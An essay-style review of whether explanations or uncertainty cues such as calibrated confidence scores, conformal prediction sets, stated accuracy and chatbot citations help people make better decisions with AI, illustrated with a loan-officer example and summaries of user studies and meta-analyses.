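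Reliability also doesn't guarantee that a system is fair. *The doctor's blind spot*, a newsletter article, describes an algorithm from the health company Optum that selected patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, as a substitute for how ill they were. Researchers estimated that this choice more than halved the number of Black patients selected. When they made the algorithm predict health outcomes instead, most of the bias disappeared. An algorithm could predict costs very accurately and still have this fault. The most useful information about Optum's algorithm was what it predicted, which the company could have disclosed without explaining any of the calculations.

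Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions that raise questions of justice. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses AI to decide which patients get one, they think it should use a readable model with rules set in advance, even if that model is somewhat less accurate. A lending decision is more like this case than like reading a scan, although a lender has no fixed number of loans to share out. The law on what lenders must tell applicants is a separate matter.

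Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a system's reliability settles what doctors should do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe, and the same prediction supports either choice. But Véliz and colleagues point out that a system that recommends a treatment may already contain value judgements of this kind. A recommendation of chemotherapy could reflect somebody's view of how much pain a longer life is worth, and the patient has no way to find out. Durán and Jongsma answer that the system should offer a ranking of suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that patients can choose by their own values. This gives patients some choice, but the ranking could still contain the same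 hidden judgement.

Their position therefore depends on people reviewing what the system recommends. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The standard for human experts

Some defenders say the demand for explanation holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that medical AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. We usually accept the reasons people give for their decisions afterwards. When a doctor adjusts a dose for a patient's age and other illnesses, she relies on associations in her own brain, which London points out are often inaccessible to others. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible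 for how they use MRI scanners even though they don't fully understand the machines.

People's stated reasons can also be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues describe a man who says he chose a seat for its comfort or the light, when the real cause was his handedness. If people cannot reliably report the causes of their choices, it seems unfair to reject a network for the same failing.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a network's calculations, because no doctor could give one of her own thinking. But it doesn't show that reasons are unnecessary. A colleague can ask a doctor whether she considered the patient's kidney disease, and the doctor can change her mind. Giving a reason also commits her to treating similar patients similarly, even if that reason was not the full cause of her decision. There is also reason to examine a widely used network more closely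 than a single doctor, because a fault in it can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once.

Equal treatment would also mean strict requirements for AI systems. Doctors qualify through years of examinations and supervised practice, and they can lose their licences. Anyone who wants to judge machines by the human standard should therefore support long testing and continued supervision.

### What users can act on

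The second argument would apply even if explanations were faithful. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe Nadeem, a relative of Ehsan's who wanted to use ChatGPT for his homework. In 2023 Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he had co-written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the publication details. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, a mistake Ehsan almost missed. Ehsan and Riedl say that knowing what activates neuron 2142 would not have helped Nadeem with his homework. Researchers can now trace more of what happens inside language models, but a circuit diagram would be little more useful to him.

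Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by its *actionability*, meaning what a user can do with it, such as change an input, contest a decision or learn when not to use the system. They describe three ways to make explanations actionable without opening the model.

*Social transparency* shows users who did what with the system's earlier outputs, when and why. In Ehsan and Riedl's scenario, a software seller called Aziz asks an AI tool what price to offer a client. The tool suggests a price and lists the main factors behind it: sales targets, prices for similar clients and costs. Aziz offers that price, but the client finds it too high and walks out. The list of factors may have been faithful, but it couldn't include events that the model had no data on. With social transparency, Aziz would have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendations, and that Jess,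 a director, had sold the product at a loss because the pandemic had cut budgets.

An earlier study by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues used this scenario with people who work with AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Ehsan and Riedl report that the information helped people judge how far to trust the AI, gave them grounds to contest its outputs, and helped organisations act together. They don't give figures for how much users' decisions improved.

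The method works with any model, even one that nobody can inspect, but it depends on the quality of colleagues' judgement. If loan officers keep overriding approvals for applicants from a poor district, the display may spread their prejudice to new staff. Showing only a percentage would encourage this. Jess's reason is more useful because Aziz can ask whether it applies to his client. A new system also has no history to show.

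*Seamful design* means showing users where a system's assumptions are likely to fail. Ehsan and Riedl compare it to a map of the places in a house where the wifi doesn't reach. People with the map can avoid those places without knowing anything about radio. In AI, a *seam* is a mismatch between the conditions designers assumed and those of actual use, as when a system trained on North American data is deployed in South Asia.

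Designers begin by imagining what could go wrong, for example that loan officers accept too many bad refusals. They then ask what they would have to do to cause that failure, which helps them find the stage of development where it could arise. One answer might be to train the network on salaried applicants without telling officers who deal with the self-employed. Finally, they decide which seams to show users and which to hide. The officer's screen might warn that the network was trained on few self-employed applicants, so that she knows when to be careful. A list of the factors behind one estimate would not show her this.

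In one study, 43 people who use AI at work went through this process on a shared whiteboard. They found that it helped reveal a system's blind spots, gave users more ways to respond and helped anticipate harms. This is evidence that the process helps people find seams, but it doesn't show that a loan officer who later reads the warnings makes better decisions. The process also can't reveal a failure that nobody imagines, and a company that chooses which seams to hide may be tempted to hide the embarrassing ones.

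*Rationale generation* produces useful reasons or advice from a system's inputs and outputs, without reading its internals. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to how people put their thoughts into words without knowing what their neurons are doing. For language models, they describe breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. A student checking a chatbot's answer that one composer died before another was born could ask it for the two dates and look them up. If either date were wrong, the student would have reason to distrust the original answer. Ehsan and Riedl report that challenging a model with generated questions has helped users tell which answers to trust.

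This works because the smaller questions test the answer without explaining how the chatbot produced it. A written rationale is riskier because a refused applicant may take it for the lender's actual reason. Páez's defence of approximate explanations doesn't help her much, since she can't tell where the approximation fails.

### Certifying systems instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of about 50 researchers, go further and propose that qualified experts verify and certify AI systems, so that ordinary users don't need post-hoc explanations. They would replace the black box with a "behavioral box", a system that people judge by outputs they can observe and check. Experts would help design the training data and give feedback while the system runs. They would set standard tests for each field, document performance under controlled conditions and record accuracy in different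 settings. A patient would rely on a certified system because she trusts the doctors who checked it, much as she relies on a prescription now.

They also consider having experts check the explanations as well, but reject this compromise because checking an unfaithful explanation would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". Their deeper objection starts from Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. They add a regress like Durán and Jongsma's, in which an incomplete explanation needs another model to explain it. But an incomplete explanation can be useful without a further model. The students who saw that the wolf classifier was relying on snow learned something important about it, and anyone could have confirmed this by testing the classifier on more photographs.

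The proposal is more moderate than its rejection of XAI suggests. Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep analysing models to find faults, and they do not object to readable models. They also make a good case that explanations of single models are inadequate for systems in which several AI agents call tools and pass work to one another. For these systems they recommend detailed logs that are hard to tamper with. The logs would explain part of the process by showing which agent did what, but not how any one network works.

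Certification is still mostly a plan, and a certificate would not guarantee that people use a system well or at all. Afroogh and colleagues mention a system called Kuro that was 90% accurate but had only 10% user engagement. Certifiers would also have to retest systems as populations and software change, or a certificate could outlast the conditions that justified it.

A model's accuracy is also harder to check in lending than in medical imaging. Experts can compare a network's reading of a scan with other tests, but a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. Unless the lender sometimes approves applicants it would normally refuse, it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its record therefore provides the least evidence about the applicants with the most reason to question its decisions.

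## How cues are produced and how accurate they are

A lender that keeps its network closed still has to decide which cues to show the loan officer alongside the output "refuse". The screen could show the network's confidence, a list of the outcomes it can't rule out, or its record on past loans. If officers also ask a chatbot about lending rules, the chatbot can link to its sources. Any of these cues can be inaccurate, and people can misread an accurate one.

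### Confidence scores

A network like the lender's gives each possible outcome a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the outcome it predicts. For the refused applicant, it predicts default with a confidence of 0.70. The network is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the prediction is right, given a confidence of p) = p

A lender rarely has many applicants with exactly the same estimate, so engineers sort past predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

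ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that were right, and conf is their average confidence. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 of the lender's past predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
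| 0.67 to 0.83 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.04, or 4%. Even with an ECE this low, the most confident predictions are wrong 7% of the time instead of the 3% that the network's confidence implies. An officer who accepts those predictions without checking them will accept more than twice as many mistakes as she expects.

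Scores with a low ECE can still be useless. The average default risk is 0.20, so a program that predicted "repays" for every applicant with a confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of about zero, but the officer couldn't use its scores to identify risky applicants. Scores also need *discrimination*, the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The AUC can measure this too, here as the chance that a right prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

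Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the large networks of the 2010s were mostly overconfident, whereas a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that the overconfidence comes from training, which rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability. A network that already gets nearly every training example right can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers have confirmed some of these findings.

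The best-known repair is *temperature scaling*. Before a network outputs probabilities, it has a raw score z for each outcome. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before converting them:

probability of outcome k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of cases the network wasn't trained on. If T is above 1, the probabilities move towards an even split. With T = 2, the applicant's 0.70 would become 0.60 and another applicant's 0.95 would become 0.81, while 0.50 would not change. No applicant crosses the lender's cut-off, so the decisions stay the same. For one 110-layer image network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and it did better than more complicated methods on most of the image tasks.

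If the network is overconfident about self-employed applicants and underconfident about salaried ones, no single value of T corrects both errors. The method also relies on future applicants resembling the ones used to choose T.

### How confident a language model is

Language models give developers more ways to measure confidence, and these measures often give different results. Developers can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. An open question has no short list of answers, so they can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True". *Certainty robustness* (2026) cites a warning that high token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible according to the training data, not verified fact. Companies that sell access to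 closed models may not let customers see the probabilities.

Agreement can be measured from a model's answers alone. A program sends the model the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer comes up. Asked ten times for the British tax-return deadline, a chatbot might give 31 January eight times and 31 October twice, for a confidence of 0.8. Both dates are right, the first for online returns and the second for paper ones, so disagreement can come from a vague question instead of a lack of knowledge. A worse problem is that a model can repeat a learned mistake all ten times. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), which surveys these methods, notes that consistency alone doesn't guarantee a right answer.

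The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a model the question and its full answer, then asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The model writes this number as it writes any other text, so the score need not match how often the model is right.

A model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, cites evidence that modern models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning,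 which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can make their calibration worse.

No method is best in every case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True". But stated confidence did best on another measure, the error rate when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. With 50 questions, all these differences are well within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, the model got almost everything wrong, and the researchers could extract a stated confidence in only three of 50 cases. Those three averaged 0.92.

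Results also depend on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two small open models on multiple-choice science questions. When the models judged their own answers true or false, the ECE was 6% to 8% for Phi-2, depending on the prompt, but 32% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Earlier comparisons contradicted one another about which method is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method comes out ahead can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even when the answers are identical. A vendor's claim that its chatbot is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the model, the questions and the method.

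*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that can make models' stated confidence more accurate. In one test, the model answered each question several times, and the researchers took the majority answer and averaged the confidence stated with it. Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. Users most need a warning on unfamiliar questions, but the error on these was still larger after training than the error on familiar questions had been before it.

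Better calibration wouldn't be enough to remove a chatbot's mistakes, because well-calibrated confidence scores can still be poor at discrimination, meaning they don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. The paper also cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one agreement-based measure across 30 model-task combinations, which is far above guessing but leaves many wrong answers with high scores.

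### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots don't usually display these scores, so people judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They collected answers to exam and trivia questions from three models and recorded each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but no score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

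| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities. On the exam questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The study's design may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so readers who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too trusting. The design is less likely to explain the AUC figures, since they depend on how the answers were ranked and not on the average level of trust. All three models are now old, and the size of the gap may have changed.

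In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted answers more when the explanation began with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

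Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed the responses, keeping only those where the wording fitted the model's confidence. Among these, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, although nobody had used a chatbot that worded its answers this way. The participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can find a better one, and the participants knew little about the subjects. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

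### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns a network's probabilities into a prediction set, or list of possible outcomes. The network can be any network, and the method doesn't require its probabilities to be calibrated. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs some past cases that the network wasn't trained on. Suppose the lender has 99 such loans and wants lists that are right 90% of the time. It would follow these steps, which *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) sets out in general form:

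1. Give each past loan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the network gave default a probability of 0.40 and the borrower defaulted, the score is 0.60.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose score would be at most 0.75. These are the outcomes with a probability of at least 0.25.

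The refused applicant has a 0.70 probability of default and a 0.30 probability of repayment, so her list contains both outcomes. An applicant with a 0.90 probability of default has only "defaults" on the list, because the probability of repayment is just 0.10.

The reason this works is a matter of counting. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score, and her true outcome is then on the list. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

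P(the list contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

A poor network also satisfies this, but its lists are longer. Requiring more certainty lengthens the lists too, and requiring 100% would put every outcome on every list.

The guarantee is an average over applicants. Suppose half of all applicants get the list "repays, defaults", which can't be wrong because it includes both outcomes. If the lists are right 90% of the time overall, the lists with a single outcome, the only ones that help the officer, are right only 80% of the time. Because the guarantee is an average, it doesn't give the probability that the list for one individual is right, but even specialists can misread it that way. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose list at the 95% level contains diseases B and D, and says this means that the disease is B or D with 95% probability.

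It also averages over possible sets of past cases. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) that a hospital normally calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients. They built lists for a network that identifies tissue types in colon images, aiming for lists that were right 90% of the time. When they calibrated it on 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave lists that were right less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. For the lender's 99 loans, the risk of falling below 85% is about 6% according to the standard theory.

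A more serious problem for the lender is that the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. A recession would break this assumption, and the lender's own policy might too, since the lender learns the outcome only for people it lends to. If all 99 loans went to applicants below the cut-off of 0.50, those borrowers are not a sample of people like the applicant at 0.70, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

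Even when the guarantee holds, a list doesn't show which of its answers are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. The refused applicant's list, for example, doesn't show that the network gave default more than twice the probability of repayment. With only two outcomes, a well-calibrated score gives the officer more information than the list does. Lists are more useful when there are many possible answers, as in medical diagnosis. For open-ended questions to a language model, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds the list from the answers the model gives most often when asked repeatedly, and harder questions get longer lists.

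### What people do with prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether the lists help. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence as a person, place or other type. A third had no help, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal lists, which varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

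People with conformal lists were more accurate than people without help on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with fixed lists of three. The comparison with fixed lists is more informative because both groups had suggestions from the same model. The conformal lists added a signal of uncertainty, since a list with one answer indicated high model confidence. They were also shorter on average, and the main experiment couldn't separate the effects of these two advantages. On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. When the researchers increased the average length of the conformal lists from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists didn't consistently make people faster.

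They also didn't make people more accurate than the model on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. An organisation that wanted only accuracy on that task would have had no reason to involve people.

Longer lists cause more problems. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 possible categories. Overall accuracy was 41% for participants without AI, 63% for those who saw the model's first choice with its confidence score, 64% for those who saw its top ten with scores, and 66% for those who saw a prediction set. All three displays helped a lot, and the differences between them were small on average.

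It mattered more for some images. On images that were easy for the model but that the researchers had distorted, for example with blur or artificial snow, people were right about 90% of the time with the model's single first choice and 80% with a prediction set. On hard, undistorted images, people were right 74% of the time with sets averaging 8 labels and 53% with sets averaging about 51. The table shows the results for images that were both distorted and hard for the model.

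| Average length of prediction set | No AI | First choice with score | Top ten with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The model's first choice was almost always wrong on these images, and people who saw it did worse than people with no AI. Prediction sets avoided this harm, but a set of 91 labels was no better than showing nothing. The choice of images also favored the method. Distortion breaks the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. The sets for the chosen images still contained the right label 90% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues say that about 80% was more typical of distorted images.

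Lists can also help some groups more than others. Lists from a single calibration may contain the right answer more often for one group of people than for another, and researchers had widely accepted that the fair solution was to equalise these rates. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this solution with another 600 participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. In one task, participants named the emotion in actors' voices. Ordinary lists raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for female voices and 36% for male ones, while lists with equalised rates raised them by 43% and 12%. Equalising the rates required longer lists for the harder group, and longer lists help people less. The researchers recommend equalising the length of the lists instead. In the loan example, equal rates could mean that self-employed applicants get "repays, defaults" much more often,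 so the officer has to decide their cases without help from the network.

### Stated accuracy and track record

A statement such as "this system was right in 85% of past cases" is the easiest cue to produce. The developer runs the system on cases whose outcomes are known and counts how many it gets right. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a network gets 45 of 50 cases right, or 90%, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

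An overall figure's main weakness is that it is the same for every case. In *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) object that users can't use it to decide which outputs to verify or reject. They suggest pairing the black box with a second program that solves each problem by looking up similar past cases. If the two agree and there are many similar cases, the user has more reason to trust the output.

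Stated accuracy is still useful for deciding how much to rely on a system in general. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which showing a model's accuracy encouraged people to think analytically and reduced overreliance. But in experiments published in 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure.

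Brief personal experience is a poor guide to a network's accuracy. Suppose the lender's network is right 85% of the time and each officer watches it handle ten cases. About one officer in five will see no mistakes, and almost as many will see three or more. If officers trust what they have seen over the official figure, these two groups will treat the same network quite differently.

In the first experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, the stated accuracy of the lists matched what participants observed. Participants were told how often the lists contained the right answer, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. On the object task, the stated rate for the conformal lists was 94%, and people picked an answer from the list 95% of the time. The figures were 92% and 92% for emotions, and 98% and 99% for names. Overall, people trusted the lists about as much as they should have, though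 they didn't necessarily reject the lists that lacked the correct answer. Because the stated and observed accuracy agreed, the experiment can't show which one people would have believed if the two had differed.

### Cited sources

A chatbot's citation is a different sort of cue because it lets the user check the answer instead of estimating how likely it is to be right. Many chatbots search the web, place the passages they find in the model's input, and have the model mark which passage goes with which sentence. Others write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. A model with no search tool can only write references from what it learned in training, and it may invent them, as ChatGPT did when Ehsan asked it about his own paper.

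A citation added after the answer is written doesn't show where the answer came from. Even when the model searches first, it may answer from its training and cite a page that merely covers the same subject. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether the answer is true, as long as the page supports it.

A citation in a chatbot's answer often doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four search chatbots. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. A chatbot could raise the second figure by citing only its safest claims, but that would leave more sentences without support.

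In 2025, Wu and colleagues found similar problems in medical answers. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. These figures are evidence that the problem exists, but it may be less common in newer chatbots.

A cited page can also support an answer that is wrong. A chatbot that gives 31 January as the tax deadline might link to a page with that date, but the page could be out of date, or it could be about online returns when the user is filing on paper. A user who opens the link has a fair chance of noticing the problem, but one who only sees that there is a link may trust the answer too much. If three in four citations are sound and the errors are independent, the chance that all five citations in an answer are sound is about 24%, and a user who checks one learns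 little about the others.

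## Whether explanations or cues lead to better decisions

A loan officer wants an explanation or a confidence score only if it helps her approve the applicants who will repay and refuse the ones who won't. Researchers test whether either one helps by giving groups of people the same cases with different information and counting each group's right answers. Researchers have now run enough of these experiments to combine the results.

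### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between fixed answers, such as approve or refuse. They performed better using AI with explanations than using no AI, with a pooled effect of 0.52 across about 4,600 participants. The advantage over AI without explanations was only 0.09, across about 7,700 participants.

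These figures are standardised mean differences. Some tasks are harder than others and some groups more varied, so Haag divides each gain by the spread of people's scores:

(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Haag also makes a slight correction for small groups. In one experiment on predicting incomes and reoffending, the standard deviation was 10.9 percentage points. At that size, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of nearly six points, and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one. With a one-point gain, a loan officer who judged 65 loans in 100 correctly with AI alone would judge 66 correctly with AI and explanations.

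Even that point is doubtful, because adding explanations had the largest effect in the studies with the highest risk of bias. Haag graded each study on this risk, the chance that its methods had distorted its result. Warning signs included not reporting how participants were assigned to groups and leaving more than a tenth of them out of the analysis. The average effect was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The true average could therefore be zero, and it is very unlikely to be large.

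The kind of explanation made little difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that score features, as SHAP does, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Chance could easily account for these differences. Haag suspects that the match between explanation and task matters more, but the studies didn't report enough to test this.

These results don't rank explanations against cues, because the comparison group mixed people who saw only the AI's prediction with people who also saw a confidence score. If confidence scores help, the advantage of explanations is larger than 0.09 over a prediction alone and smaller than 0.09 over a prediction with a score. The average also leaves out experiments that showed explanations only after each decision, as feedback, so it doesn't include any improvement this feedback might bring to an officer's later decisions.

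### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a harder test, comparing people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23, so there was no complementary performance.

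Vaccaro and colleagues then checked whether the results depended on what the AI showed people. Neither an explanation nor a confidence score made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. The evidence doesn't fully support that suggestion, because they were comparing different experiments, and those with explanations might also have had harder cases or less careful participants. A confidence score that helped on some tasks and hurt on others could also show no effect on average. They suspect that effects like this exist but say they had too few studies to detect them.

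The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI alone, but adding people made the result worse by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If a lender's network is right about 85 applicants in 100 and its officers are right about 80, the lender should expect the two together to fall short of 85, and the analysis gives no evidence that explanations or confidence scores would reliably close the gap.

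### The first direct comparisons

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, directly compared different kinds of help with the same predictions by randomly assigning them to 300 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 cases, predicting either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that was enough to produce it, whatever the other details of the case.

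When predicting incomes, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but adding explanations to the predictions made no significant difference (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, none of the three groups did significantly better than another. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI were more accurate than the AI on the 50 cases they judged, and ten of those 14 had seen predictions about reoffending without explanations. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its mistakes, but explanations didn't significantly improve that sense.

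That experiment had no group with a confidence score. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) summarises three early studies that compared explanations with cues. In the oldest, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. An explanation without a prediction barely helped them. A prediction with a statement of the program's high accuracy helped about as much as a prediction with an explanation, or slightly more.

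Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes. Seeing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but seeing explanations did not. Papantonis and Belle say the confidence score also made people's decisions more accurate, whereas Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, report that the study found no evidence of this. Cau and Spano's account fits the original paper's conclusion that knowing when to trust a model may not be enough to improve decisions if people know nothing that the model doesn't.

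Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that the two together had a fair chance of outperforming either alone. People who saw the AI's predictions with confidence scores did so. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

By 2021, the evidence favoured cues over explanations. It came mostly from tasks with short answers and from explanations that highlighted words or features. Language models can now write an argument for an answer, which is a different kind of help from highlighting.

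### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written arguments with probabilities on two tasks. One used visual puzzles in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The participants were science and engineering students, 100 for the puzzles and 80 for the logic questions, with 20 in each group. The researchers chose ten difficult items for each task so that the AI was right on six.

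Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer scored highest, but the differences among the four were not significant. On the logic questions, the students who saw written explanations clearly did best. The table divides the results by whether the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer would give an accuracy of 60%.

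| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Found the right answer when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
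| Logic | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last row shows the best result for explanations in any of these experiments. Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which shows appropriate reliance rather than just more trust. They were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. It is unclear whether this was complementary performance, because no group answered the logic questions without AI.

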